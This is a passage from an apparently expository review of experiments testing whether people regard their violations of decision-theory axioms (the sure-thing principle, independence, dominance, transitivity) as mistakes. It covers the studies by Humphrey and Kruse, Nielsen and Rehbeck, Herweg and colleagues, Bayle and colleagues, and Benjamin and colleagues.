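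The software then showed participants their answers to the two Allais problems, with an argument about how some economists would view them. Those who had violated the sure-thing principle saw Savage's position, and those who had complied saw Allais's. Participants read in the instructions that they did not have to follow the economists' advice and that there were no right or wrong answers. Participants then made the two choices again, bringing the total to 32. At the end, the computer drew one of the 32 choices at random and paid it out. Participants earned €13.05 on average, including €5 for taking part.

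Humphrey and Kruse included the other 28 problems to check that people behaved online as they do in a laboratory. They took these problems from earlier studies of violations of expected utility and found the predicted violations in nine of 12 tests.

Before reading any argument, 87 people followed the sure-thing principle and 60 broke it. The 60 split fairly evenly between the Allais choices and the reverse pair (the risky lottery in the first problem and the safe one in the second), so the usual tendency towards the Allais choices was missing. The ticket display may have contributed, since it lines up the outcomes that Savage wanted people to ignore. Other experimenters have also found that the tendency appears with some prizes and odds but not others.

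The table shows what the same people did after reading the argument against their own answers.

| Before the argument | Complied afterwards | Allais choices afterwards | Reverse pair afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied (read Allais's case) | 54 | 31 | 2 | 87 |
| Broke the principle (read Savage's case) | 32 | 19 | 9 | 60 |
| Total | 86 | 50 | 11 | 147 |

The number of people who complied barely changed, from 87 to 86. But the violations were now mostly of one kind, with 50 people making the Allais choices and 11 choosing the reverse pair. If the two kinds were equally likely, a split this uneven would almost never occur by chance.

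Two shifts produced this pattern. Allais's argument moved 31 people from complying to the Allais choices. Savage's argument moved 32 people to complying, 16 from the reverse pair and 16 from the Allais choices. Humphrey and Kruse suggest that people readily correct a violation when nobody can offer a good reason for it. They know of no argument for the reverse pair, whereas many people find the reason for the Allais choices persuasive.

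They conclude that Allais was right and that it can be reasonable to break the sure-thing principle. The best evidence for this is the 17 people (12% of the sample) who made the Allais choices at the start and kept them after reading Savage's argument. The 31 people who switched to the Allais choices are weaker evidence, because they had read only Allais's argument when they switched.

### How the total can stay the same while people switch

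An experimenter who reported only the totals would have said that 59% of people complied before the arguments and 59% afterwards, and readers might have concluded that the arguments did nothing. In fact 65 people, or 44% of the sample, crossed from one side to the other. Of those who had broken the principle, 32 came to comply, and of those who had complied, 33 came to break it:

87 + 32 − 33 = 86.

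The near-perfect balance depends on how many people started on each side. Of the people who read Savage's argument, 53% switched to complying (32 of 60), while 38% of those who read Allais's argument stopped complying (33 of 87). The higher rate applied to the smaller group, so almost equal numbers switched in each direction.

With a different starting split, the same two rates would have changed the total. Suppose that 75 of 150 people comply at first. Savage's argument would persuade 40 of the 75 violators to switch, and Allais's would persuade about 28 of the 75 compliers, so compliance would rise from 75 to about 87. If 135 of the 150 complied at first, Savage's argument would persuade eight people to switch and Allais's about 51, so compliance would fall to about 92. Two experimenters could therefore find the same switching rates but report opposite effects of explaining the principle,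 because their participants started with different levels of compliance.

The design also encourages everyone to change their answer, because each person reads only the case against their own. Some of the 33 people who stopped complying might have gone back if they had read Savage's reply, and some of the 32 who began to comply might have gone back after reading Allais's. Humphrey and Kruse stopped after one round, so nobody answered again after reading both sides.

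Some of the switching would also have happened without any argument. Suppose that each person has a one in five chance of changing each answer when asked again, for no particular reason. Someone who complied at first will break the principle if exactly one of her two answers changes, and the chance of that is

2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%.

The same figure applies to switches from violating the principle to complying with it. Random changes at this rate would lead about 28 of the 87 compliers to violate it and about 19 of the 60 violators to comply. The 28 is not far below the 33 who actually stopped complying.

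Random changes cannot explain why 31 compliers switched to the Allais choices and two to the reverse pair, though, because a complier who changes one answer at random is as likely to end up with one as the other. Most of them must have been responding to what they had read. Humphrey and Kruse did not include a comparison group that chose again without reading anything, which would be needed to measure how many people changed their choices because of each argument.

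### Was one argument simply better?

Humphrey and Kruse describe Allais's argument as more persuasive than Savage's because 31 people moved from complying to the Allais choices while 16 moved the other way, a difference that chance would produce about 3% of the time. But many more people read Allais's argument, and Savage's did at least as well per reader. Allais's argument persuaded 31 of its 87 readers, or 36%. Savage's persuaded 16 of the 33 to 42 people who had started with the Allais choices, or between 38% and 48%.

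Either way, the comparison is between two texts, one for each side, and a clear sentence or a vivid example may persuade a reader when the principle behind it would not. Allais's case may also be easier to state briefly. Most people already know what it is like to want a sure thing, whereas Savage's case requires them to compare two rows of tickets and see why most of the tickets can be ignored. A participant who didn't follow Savage's argument and kept her first answers would count as having rejected the principle.

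Humphrey and Kruse recognise this danger. They argue that it is smaller in their design than in experiments that state an axiom in the abstract, because they give participants an argument that applies the principle to the choices they have already made. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that participants understood the argument. A few questions about the text before the second round would have helped to check this.

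The objection most weakens any ranking of the two arguments, since a better writer could reverse the order. It does less harm to the finding that both arguments can persuade people, because clumsy writing would tend to make that effect look smaller. The claim that many people reject the sure-thing principle falls in between, because it depends on Savage's text being written well enough that those who resisted it had understood the point. To separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the writing, an experimenter could commission several versions of each argument from different writers and see whether the results vary more between sides or between versions.

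### Persuasion or politeness

Some of the switching may also have been a demand effect. The screen told participants what "some economists" would think of their choices and then asked them to choose again, which many people would take as a hint to switch. Humphrey and Kruse offer two replies.

Their first reply is that people who only wanted to please would follow either argument equally often. Yet 53% of the people who read Savage's argument followed it, compared with 36% of those who read Allais's, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. But Savage's argument is easier to comply with. A person who has broken the principle can satisfy it by changing either answer, while a person who has complied can reach the Allais choices only by changing one particular answer. Someone who wanted to be agreeable and changed an answer at random would therefore always satisfy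 Savage's argument but would satisfy Allais's only half the time. The gap could arise even if people ignored the merits of both arguments.

The second reply is more convincing. In her doctoral thesis, Kruse (2022) compared people who read only the argument against their own choices with people who read both arguments. Both groups were about equally likely to switch. Showing both arguments hides which answer the experimenter might favour, so if people had been switching mainly to please the experimenter, they should have switched less often after reading both. The result also eases the worry about one-sided arguments, because it suggests that reading the case for their original choices would not have stopped many people from switching. The invitation to choose again may still have prompted some of the switching in both groups.

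Paying participants does little to discourage politeness here, because each repeated choice had only a one in 32 chance of being the one that counted. To avoid seeming stubborn, someone could give up a lottery worth €1 more to her and lose only about three cents on average.

Humphrey and Kruse could have estimated the demand effect by showing readers an argument for the reverse pair. They know of no good one, but a bad one would have served the purpose, just as a control rule does. If a third of readers had followed the bad argument, the 36% who followed Allais's argument would be much weaker evidence that it persuaded people.

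### The follow-up

Humphrey and Kruse returned to the question in *The normative force of Savage's axiom and the Allais paradoxes: More evidence* (2025). They had said in their earlier article that their next study would apply the method to pairs like Tversky and Kahneman's Problems 5 and 7. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) write in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that participants in both studies often kept choices that broke an axiom after reading the case against them, and that Humphrey and Kruse took this to mean that people found those choices reasonable in context.

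The pattern may extend beyond gambles. Humphrey and Meickmann (2022) ran a similar test of stationarity, the principle that someone who prefers a smaller payment today to a larger one next month should still prefer it when both payments are delayed by a year. Their results resembled those for the sure-thing principle. As with the Allais choices, people who break stationarity can give a reason, since getting something now can seem different in kind from getting it a little sooner.

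If people mainly keep the violations they can defend, the number of mistakes an experimenter finds depends partly on which axioms she tests. Humphrey and Kruse suggest this may explain why Nielsen and Rehbeck, who used a different method and a wider range of axioms, found that people changed their choices more often than they gave up the axiom.

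## Showing people that they broke a rule they had endorsed

A person who keeps the Allais choices after reading Savage's argument may never have accepted his principle. To allow for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people which principles they wanted to follow before giving them any gambles to choose between. If a participant's choices then broke a principle she had picked, they showed her both together, and she could change her choices, drop the principle or leave both unchanged. This design separates people who reject a principle from people who accept it but leave the conflict unresolved.

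The main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, who earned about $14 for an hour's work.

### Choosing rules before gambles

Nielsen and Rehbeck tested six axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, you also pick A when only A and B are on offer. |
| Dominance (in full, first-order stochastic dominance) | If A gives you a better chance than B of winning more than any amount you name, or at least as good a chance, you pick A. |
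| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, you pick A over C. |
| Independence | If you pick A over B, you also pick a mixture of A and C over the same mixture of B and C. |
| Branch independence | If two mixtures have a part in common, swapping that part for another common part does not change which you pick. |
| Consistency | If you pick A over B once, you pick A over B every time. |

The Allais choices break branch independence, because Situation 2 differs from Situation 1 only in what the shared 89% chance pays.

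The experiment presented each axiom as a "rule", with a written description and a picture in which coloured circles stood for lotteries. Participants knew that the prizes ranged from $0 to $30, but not what the lotteries were. The instructions compared a rule to an algorithm that uses a person's first choices to work out a later one. For each rule, the participant decided whether she wanted it to determine the later choice or preferred to choose for herself. She had to wait at least 30 seconds before answering.

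If the experimenters' dice picked one of these decisions for payment, the participant made the first choices with real lotteries. The computer then made the last choice by applying the rule if she had selected it; otherwise she made that choice herself. She did not learn which rule was involved, because someone who knew and regretted selecting a bad rule could have given false first answers to get the lottery she wanted.

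Nielsen and Rehbeck regard this as a demanding test of an axiom's appeal, since people generally dislike having choices made for them. The test is less informative about people who turn a rule down, because a participant who agrees with transitivity and expects to follow it anyway gains nothing by selecting it except having one fewer choice to make.

Participants might also select rules to save effort, or because a rule from an experimenter sounds authoritative. To measure this, Nielsen and Rehbeck gave each axiom a control rule that prescribed the opposite. Under the control rule for transitivity, for example, anyone who picks A over B and B over C should pick C over A. Each control rule looked like the real one and paid in the same way. Participants judged 18 rules, including six meaningless ones that made the pairs harder to spot.

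Control rules can detect people who agree to anything, but they are a weak test of subtler pressure. A participant may see that the control rule for transitivity is absurd and still accept an axiom only because it sounds sensible. Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that they made the control rules unappealing on purpose and suggest that later experimenters try neutral rules or rules that are only mostly true.

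### The reconciliation screen

Participants next made choices in 33 lottery problems. Nielsen and Rehbeck adapted most of these from earlier experiments in which many people had broken the axioms. Their online appendix lists the lotteries, including this pair, which tests dominance:

- Lottery A: a 10% chance of $2, a 5% chance of $16 and an 85% chance of $19.
- Lottery B: a 5% chance of $2, a 5% chance of $3 and a 90% chance of $19.

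B is better than A. If each lottery has a hundred tickets, arranged from the worst prize to the best, B pays $1 more than A on tickets 6 to 10, $3 more on tickets 11 to 15, and the same on all the others. But a reader who compares the prizes in order will probably prefer A, because $16 is much better than $3 and the other prizes match.

After the lottery problems came the reconciliation step. In the example that Nielsen and Rehbeck reproduce, a participant has selected the rule about irrelevant alternatives, and one of her problems offered three lotteries:

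- Black: a 20% chance of $10.
- Grey: a 40% chance of $6.
- White: a 20% chance of $7.

She picked black when the options were black, grey and white, but picked grey when only black and grey were offered. White is plainly worse than black, so it is a decoy like those Gaudeul and Crosetto used in their petrol experiment. Its presence seems to have changed which of the other two she preferred.

The screen showed the rule and both of her answers, with the lotteries matched to the circles in the picture. A short text explained that she had chosen a different lottery from the one the rule required. She could switch her second answer to black, switch her first answer to grey, drop the rule, combine these changes or do nothing. The screen favoured none of these options, and the wording was the same when someone had broken a control rule.

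Participants could revise their answers on a separate screen for each violation. They had six such screens on average, and at least one participant had 22. Both the original and revised answers could be drawn for payment, so, unlike in Breig and Feldman's design, a participant who liked both lotteries could change her answer just to get a chance at each.

### What people endorsed and what they changed

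Most participants wanted to follow the axioms. On average, about 85% selected each axiom, from 82% for branch independence to 90% for dominance, while about 10% selected each control rule. Three in five selected all six axioms, and nearly two thirds selected no control rules.

People who had selected an axiom were no more likely to follow it than people who had rejected it. The first group broke it in 30% of the problems that tested it and the second in 24%, but the difference could be due to chance. MacCrimmon and Larsson had found a similar mismatch between the rules people rated highly and the gambles they chose.

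In 468 cases, a participant broke an axiom she had selected. The table shows how these cases ended, with the control rules in the last row for comparison.

| Axiom | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 8% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 2% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
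| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 5% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 1% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Control rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

("Other" covers people who changed their choices and also dropped the rule, or whose new choices still broke it.)

Nielsen and Rehbeck count the 47% as choices that people themselves regarded as mistakes. When people settled a conflict by changing only their choices or only the rule, they changed their choices 79% of the time if the rule was an axiom and 36% of the time if it was a control rule.

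The overall share of changed choices, 47%, depends heavily on the mix of problems. Dominance accounts for 194 of the 468 violations, partly because four problems tested it and only one tested branch independence. Giving each axiom equal weight raises the share to 57%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often violations are mistakes in general, because Nielsen and Rehbeck picked problems that would produce many violations.

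The control rules also suggest that some changes were not corrections. People changed their choices to fit a control rule in 20% of cases, though hardly anyone could have had a good reason to. If people would change their choices at the same rate to fit any rule they had selected, the appeal of the axioms explains only about 27 of the 47 percentage points. This adjustment is rough, because people who select a control rule may be more confused or more compliant than others.

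Nielsen and Rehbeck partly addressed that worry by looking at participants who had selected both an axiom and its opposite, the control rule. These participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 40% of violations of the axiom, but in only 19% of violations of the control rule. When they saw the two contradictory rules together, 70% dropped exactly one of them, and about nine in ten of those dropped the control rule.

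One of the independence problems resembles Tversky and Kahneman's Problems 5 and 7. It offered a choice between a sure $10 and an 80% chance of $13.50, and then between a 25% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $13.50. Nielsen and Rehbeck report that 37 people selected the independence axiom and then broke it on this problem. Of these, 11 (fewer than a third) changed their choices to fit the axiom, four dropped the axiom, 21 left the inconsistency in place, and one made new choices that still broke the axiom.

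### Independence in a larger sample

Nielsen and Rehbeck tested independence again online with 500 college-educated Americans. To make the reconciliation step easier, they asked each participant directly whether she still wanted the rule, and whether she wanted to keep her own choices or have choices that fitted the rule. She had to answer even if she wanted to change nothing.

Far more people still selected the independence axiom (75%) than its opposite, the control rule (25%). But people responded to violations of the two rules in almost the same way.

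| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Its control rule | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

The same proportion of participants changed their choices to fit a rule that makes no sense as changed them to fit independence. After the rough adjustment from the laboratory, the appeal of independence would therefore explain none of the changes here, although any one participant may have been correcting a mistake.

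Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that inattentive answers blurred the difference. This is plausible, because people who did worse on questions about the instructions were more likely to select the control rule. But inattention probably isn't the whole explanation, because the results for independence were also weak in the laboratory. People there changed their choices to fit independence in 34% of violations and to fit its control rule in 24%, and chance could explain the difference between the two sets of responses.

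### The reanalysis and a new sample

Other researchers have used the original experiment to support broad claims. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reviewed 86 papers that cite the experiment and found that 55 used it as evidence that people see violations of axioms as mistakes, or are willing to correct them. They then reran the analysis on the original data and ran a new experiment.

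Bayle and colleagues reproduced Nielsen and Rehbeck's results using the original code. But the original analysis had treated each violation as if it came from a different person, when one participant could contribute many. Bayle and colleagues instead calculated the share of violations that each person corrected, and allowed for several results coming from the same person. Across all six axioms together, people still changed their choices more often to fit an axiom than to fit a control rule. For single axioms, the difference was reliable only for independence of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity.

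The other four axioms failed the comparison with their control rules in different ways. People changed their choices in 79% of violations of consistency and 43% of violations of its control rule, but there were only seven violations of the control rule. For branch independence, there were only eight. These samples are too small to show that there is no difference. For independence, the lack of a difference is more convincing because the online study had hundreds of violations of each rule. For dominance, people changed their choices more often to fit the control rule than the axiom (44% against 29%), though there were again few violations of the control rule.

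For their new experiment, Bayle and colleagues recruited 451 Americans online and tested only irrelevant alternatives. They also changed some of the lotteries so that each conflict involved a different pair. In the original problems, the same two lotteries appeared repeatedly, which could leave a participant unsure which of several answers to change.

On average, people who had selected and broken the axiom changed their choices to correct 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for people who had selected and broken the control rule. The difference is well beyond chance, and Bayle and colleagues regard the result as a successful replication with a smaller effect.

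The new result supports a narrower claim than the original. By the same measure, the Ohio participants corrected about 71% of their violations of this axiom and 17% of their violations of its control rule. Participants in both samples favoured the axiom over its opposite. But most violations in Ohio looked like mistakes by Nielsen and Rehbeck's definition, while only about one in five did in the new sample.

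Many of the new participants may not have understood the rules. While 78% selected the axiom, 51% selected its opposite, so at least 29% selected both. Someone who selects two rules that give opposite answers either has not understood them or is trying to avoid making choices, and has little reason to correct a violation of either rule.

### Opening every choice to revision

Nielsen and Rehbeck let people reconsider their violations of an axiom only if they had selected that axiom. The 468 violations therefore don't include violations by people who turned an axiom down, broke it and would have stood by their choices, although these people reject the axiom most clearly.

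Herweg and colleagues included such people in an experiment at the University of Bonn in 2022. They tested four rules: dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence. They called these "choice assistants" because they feared that German students would feel obliged to follow a "rule". They left out the control rules, whose presence may make ordinary axioms look good by comparison. At the reconciliation step, each participant saw together all her choices relating to an axiom and could revise any of them, including those that already fitted it (a form of placebo reconsideration).

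They also picked lotteries that gave people a possible reason to break the axioms, namely to avoid regret. In their main dominance problem, the winning number determines what both lotteries pay:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Lottery 1 has slightly better odds. Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but Lottery 1 gives a 42% chance of €9 and Lottery 2 only 38%. However, someone who picks Lottery 1 has a 20% chance of getting nothing and learning that Lottery 2 would have paid €30. A person who badly wants to avoid that experience might prefer Lottery 2.

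The consistency axiom also differed. Nielsen and Rehbeck had asked the same question twice. The Bonn participants answered two questions with the same odds and prizes, but the winning numbers for each prize changed. A participant who answered them differently was rejecting something closer to the reduction principle, which says that only the probabilities matter.

Without control rules for comparison, support for the axioms was lower and more varied. It was 83% for dominance, 68% for transitivity, 54% for consistency and 40% for branch independence. As in Ohio, selecting an axiom made no difference to whether people followed it.

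Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and following it. They called it intentional if she ended up not endorsing the axiom and still breaking it. With 237 people and four axioms there were 948 cases to classify:

- 59% involved no violation.
- 25% were clear violations of one kind or the other. About 70% of these were intentional and 30% were mistakes.
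- 16% did not fit either definition.

Intentional violations made up 45% of the clear cases for dominance, 73% for transitivity, 75% for consistency and 91% for branch independence. When Herweg and colleagues counted only people who had endorsed the axiom at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom, to 13% for dominance, a little under half for transitivity and consistency, and 62.5% for branch independence.

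The 70% figure probably overstates how many violations are deliberate, because a violation counts as a mistake only if the participant goes back and changes her choices. If she changes nothing and had turned down the choice assistant, it counts as intentional. More than two thirds of the intentional violations came from people who had turned down the axiom at the start. Some of them will have objected to it, but others may just have wanted to choose for themselves.

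The same objection applies to the results for individual participants. Herweg and colleagues could classify fewer than half of them. Of those, 24% never broke an axiom, 24% made only mistakes, and 52% broke at least one axiom intentionally and made no mistakes.

### Why the two experiments disagree

A 2024 version of the same Bonn paper, published by the research network CESifo, contains a comparison that helps to explain the disagreement. Herweg and colleagues showed a third group, of 112 people, the lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format, which listed prizes and chances without showing how the prizes in one lottery matched up with those in the other. They then counted this group's violations the way Nielsen and Rehbeck had.

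| Violations of the four shared axioms | Number | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonn | 95 | 11% | 36% | 52% | 2% |
| Ohio | 309 | 44% | 14% | 38% | 4% |

So the Bonn participants still favoured their choices over the axioms when counted by the Ohio study's method. Herweg and colleagues also applied their own definitions to the Ohio data. Some Ohio participants had broken an axiom they never selected, and they had no chance to revise. Even if all of those violations were intentional, about two thirds of the clear violations in Ohio would still be mistakes. The counting method affects the size of the results, but it cannot explain why the two studies reached opposite results.

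The choice of problems probably explains much of the difference between the experiments, because people broke the same transitivity rule in different ways. The online appendix shows that in Ohio, 32 of the 41 violations came from problems comparing one gamble with sure amounts rising from $14 to $16.50. A participant broke transitivity there if, for example, she preferred a sure $14.50 to the gamble but the gamble to a sure $15. Almost anyone would call that a slip, and people corrected 22 of the 32.

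The Bonn problems used lotteries like these, where each column is one of three possible results of the draw:

| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Lottery B | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Lottery C | €9 | €9 | €9 |

A person who fears regret might pick B over A because of the second result, C over B because of the third, and A over C because of the first. Her choices form a cycle, which violates transitivity, but she has a reason for each one. In the group that saw Nielsen and Rehbeck's format, nobody corrected any of the 42 violations of transitivity by changing only their choices.

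Regret cannot fully explain the circular choices, however. Herweg and colleagues found similar shares of intentional violations whether or not people could see which prizes went together, though hiding this information should have removed much of the reason for such choices. Participants may have had other reasons, or may not have bothered to change their choices.

Other differences between the experiments could matter. Participants in Ohio read that their choices were inconsistent with the rule, while those in Bonn saw only what the choice assistant would have picked. Benjamin and colleagues had already criticised the Ohio design for presenting a simple, plausible rule without any argument against it. Herweg and colleagues changed the wording, the lotteries and the format of the revisions at once, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

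### Rejection, or failure to see the conflict

In more than a third of the Ohio violations, people kept both the axiom and the choices that broke it. They may not have accepted the axiom, at least for those choices. Bayle and colleagues interpret violations of independence this way, and note that Humphrey and Kruse also found many people unmoved by arguments for a closely related principle. But Bayle and colleagues also suggest that independence may be too complex for people to recognise their violations as mistakes. These explanations compete, because people have to understand what an axiom implies before they can reject it on its merits.

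Participants who rejected the independence rule outright should have dropped it, which they could do on the same screen. In the Ohio laboratory, participants dropped the rule in 16% of violations and left the conflict unresolved in 47%. By keeping the rule, they accepted the chance that the computer would use it to make a paid choice for them.

A milder form of rejection fits these figures better. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler's argument that a person can reasonably value a rule in general and still break it in a particular case. Someone might want to follow independence in most choices but make an exception when one option is certain. The instructions told people to select a rule only if it would always give them their favourite option, but participants may not have taken "always" literally.

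The complexity explanation starts from a pattern in the Ohio results. The experimenters presented independence, branch independence and dominance using mixtures of lotteries, and for each of these axioms people left between 41% and 49% of conflicts alone. For the three simpler axioms, the range was 13% to 19%. Bayle and colleagues cite evidence that people are worse at valuing a lottery over lotteries than a simple lottery, and that people with higher cognitive ability are better at reducing a lottery over lotteries to a simple one.

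Dominance offers the best test of this explanation because people had little apparent reason to reject it in the Ohio problems. They could not have been avoiding regret over a particular draw, since they did not know which outcomes of the two lotteries would occur together. Dominance was also the most popular axiom. Yet people left the conflict unresolved in 49% of violations and dropped the axiom in another 21%, a higher share than for independence. Many of them had probably not seen that one lottery was better. In Bonn, where the same format happened to make the better lottery obvious, none of the 112 participants picked the worse one.

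If confused people sometimes drop even dominance, then dropping an axiom, including independence, is not good evidence that someone rejected it on reflection.

A rule's complexity does not explain everything. Transitivity is simple, yet the Bonn participants rarely changed their choices to fit it. Consistency is even simpler, yet people in Ohio broke it more often than branch independence. They corrected their violations of consistency at a high rate, but that may also have little to do with understanding, because Nielsen and Rehbeck tested it with pairs of lotteries that people tend to find about equally good. A participant who hardly cares which lottery she gets can make her answers match without giving up one she clearly prefers.

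Some people may also have understood the conflict but not cared enough to resolve it. In the main Ohio experiment, participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they could revise a violation of a given axiom and 40% the last time, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version, where deciding for oneself cost $1, people selected more rules and so had more conflicts to consider. The share they left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Nielsen and Rehbeck also asked participants to rank the axioms they had selected against an extra $1, and 46% valued the chance to reconsider their choices for at least one axiom more than the dollar.

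The online study gives the most direct evidence about independence, because it measured how well people understood the instructions and how well they did on puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Nielsen and Rehbeck estimated that, among people with similar puzzle scores, each additional correct answer about the instructions was associated with about one-fifth lower odds of leaving a conflict in place rather than dropping the axiom. This supports the view that some people leave conflicts in place because they have not understood them.

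But people who were better at the puzzles did not move more towards independence. People with below-average scores changed their choices in 36% of violations and dropped the axiom in 17%, compared with 27% and 30% for people with above-average scores. Those who changed their choices made their first click after 28 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that quick answers may reflect strong preferences, or that some people use a rule to settle choices they find difficult. One participant wrote that the choices they switched were "the ones that troubled me most to choose".

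These are correlations, and a high puzzle score does not guarantee that someone understood independence. Still, they are evidence against the idea that everyone who sees the conflict will change their choices to follow the axiom. A clearer explanation of independence would probably leave fewer conflicts unresolved, but some people would resolve them by dropping the axiom and keeping their choices.

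## Showing people the same investment choice in two frames

Benjamin and colleagues asked students to make the same investment choice in different frames. When a student's answers conflicted, they showed the answers side by side and asked whether the two situations were different enough to justify different choices. They mentioned no rules, and they criticised Nielsen and Rehbeck for showing people an appealing rule without any case against it. Earlier experimenters had shown people two wordings at once, but had not first asked each person to answer both.

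Benjamin and colleagues released the study as a working paper in October 2020 and revised it in September 2021. It had not appeared in a journal by mid-2026.

### The retirement tree

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball recruited 596 students at Cornell University in 2013 and 2014, most of them aged 18 to 22. They invited the 275 who took part in 2014 to come back two to four weeks later, and 237 did. Students received $40.25 for each visit, whatever they chose. The results below are for the 237 who returned, unless stated otherwise.

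The students imagined investing for retirement. Each amount was the after-tax money they could spend each year from age 65, and they would have no other money. They also had to assume good health, free medical insurance, no inflation and no social security payments.

Every question came from one decision tree. With one of the sets of amounts, it looked like this:

- At 35, the investor chooses A, which pays $100,000 a year for certain, or B, a risky portfolio that is equally likely to do badly or well by the time she is 50.
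- If it does badly, she chooses C, which pays $72,000 for certain, or D, an even chance of $52,000 or $108,000.
- If it does well, she chooses E, which pays $150,000 for certain, or F, an even chance of $108,000 or $225,000.

The tree allows five complete plans: A, BCE, BCF, BDE and BDF. An investor who follows BDF takes the risk at every step.

### Seven frames and the axioms between them

The students made 37 choices across seven frames, which run from a single decision to a bare list of odds.

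| Frame | What the student saw |
|---|---|
| One decision alone | C or D (or E or F), without the rest of the tree |
| One decision on the tree | The same decision, with the rest of the tree in grey as things that could have happened but did not |
| Two decisions on the tree | C or D and E or F together, before she knows which she will face, with A in grey |
| Whole plan | A or B first, then C or D and E or F |
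| Pairs of plans | Two of the five plans, each marked on the tree |
| Two-stage lotteries | The same pairs, drawn as lotteries with up to two rounds of chance |
| One-stage lotteries | The same pairs, with the odds multiplied out |

An axiom links each frame to the next by requiring the same choice in both.

| Axiom | Frames it links | What should make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance of background counterfactuals | One decision alone, one decision on the tree | Knowing what else could have happened |
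| Simple actions = state-contingent actions | One decision on the tree, two decisions on the tree | Choosing before or after she knows which decision she faces |
| Irrelevance of counterfactual choices | Two decisions on the tree, whole plan | Having made the earlier choice between A and B |
| Shift from nodewise to pairwise | Whole plan, pairs of plans | Building a plan step by step or picking it from a pair |
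| Complete strategies = implied lotteries | Pairs of plans, two-stage lotteries | Seeing a plan or only the lottery it produces |
| Reduction of compound lotteries | Two-stage lotteries, one-stage lotteries | One round of chance or two |

Benjamin and colleagues prove that these six axioms, together with transitivity and two technical assumptions they did not test, are equivalent to expected utility theory for choices made over time. In effect, they broke independence, which many people find hard to follow, into steps small enough to judge without an explanation. A student who accepts every step is committed to the conclusion. But no one in the experiment saw the conclusion, so no one could accept every step and then object to it.

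### One conflict from start to finish

The easiest conflict to follow comes from reduction of compound lotteries. Plans BDE and BDF differ only in what the investor does if the portfolio has done well.

| Plan | As a two-stage lottery | As a one-stage lottery |
|---|---|---|
| BDE | 50% chance of D ($52,000 or $108,000, equally likely), 50% chance of $150,000 | 25% chance of $52,000, 25% of $108,000, 50% of $150,000 |
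| BDF | 50% chance of D, 50% chance of F ($108,000 or $225,000, equally likely) | 25% chance of $52,000, 50% of $108,000, 25% of $225,000 |

Each row gives the same odds twice. In BDF, for instance, the investor can reach $108,000 through D or through F, with a 25% chance of each. But 25% of the students chose the safer plan, BDE, when they saw two-stage lotteries, and 43% chose it when they saw one-stage lotteries. (These figures combine all the sets of amounts.)

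Suppose a student picks BDF from the two-stage pictures and BDE from the one-stage pictures. Later in the session both answers appear on one screen, under a sentence telling her that she chose BDF over BDE in one question but BDE over BDF in another. She then goes through these steps:

1. She decides whether the two situations are different enough for different choices to make sense, or whether the choices should be the same.
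2. If she wants different choices, she keeps both answers and gives a reason. She can reply that the situations are different enough, that some of the options are equally good to her, that she chose what she thought the experimenters wanted, that she does not know which options she prefers, or that she does not know or is confused. She can also write a reason of her own.
3. If she wants the same choice, she decides which answer better represents her preference, BDF over BDE or BDE over BDF. She can also say that she has changed her mind and wants different choices after all, and either keep her two answers (and give a reason, as in step 2) or reverse both.
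4. If she changes anything, she sees a picture of her new choices and confirms them.
5. She then gives a reason for the change. She can reply that she made a mistake at first or that answering all the questions changed what she wants. The remaining replies are the same as in step 2, except that she cannot say the situations are different.

The students from 2013 wrote their reasons freely, while those from 2014 picked from these lists.

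The students also went through the same steps for a random quarter of the pairs of answers that already agreed, as a placebo. For these pairs, the sentence at the top told the student that she had made the same choice in both questions. Over the two visits, the average student saw about 17 conflicting pairs and 21 placebo pairs.

Students' choices in the three frames with pairs of plans can also form cycles, which violate transitivity. A student whose choices did so could rank the plans or tick a box to refuse to rank them. To avoid hinting that such cycles are wrong, Benjamin and colleagues had earlier told all the students about a game-show winner called Ian Trantivi, whose preferences among three piles of prizes form a cycle. A little over half the students could imagine feeling like him.

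At each visit, the students worked through their conflicts, then their cycles, and then any conflicts and cycles that remained or had newly appeared.

### How many conflicts the students settled

When students saw a conflict between two of their answers, they made the two answers consistent 46.0% of the time, left both unchanged 49% of the time, and reversed both 5% of the time. On the placebo screens, they made changes 1.9% of the time.

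So the students did not change answers just because someone invited them to. The placebos are a weaker check on whether students felt pressure to be consistent. A student who thinks the experimenters want matching answers will change one when they conflict and leave them alone when they match, which would produce the same gap between 46.0% and 1.9%.

Over the whole experiment, the share of possible inconsistencies that students committed fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. The median student began with six conflicts and ended with one. The share of students with no conflicts rose from 4% to 34%, though 15% still had more than five at the end.

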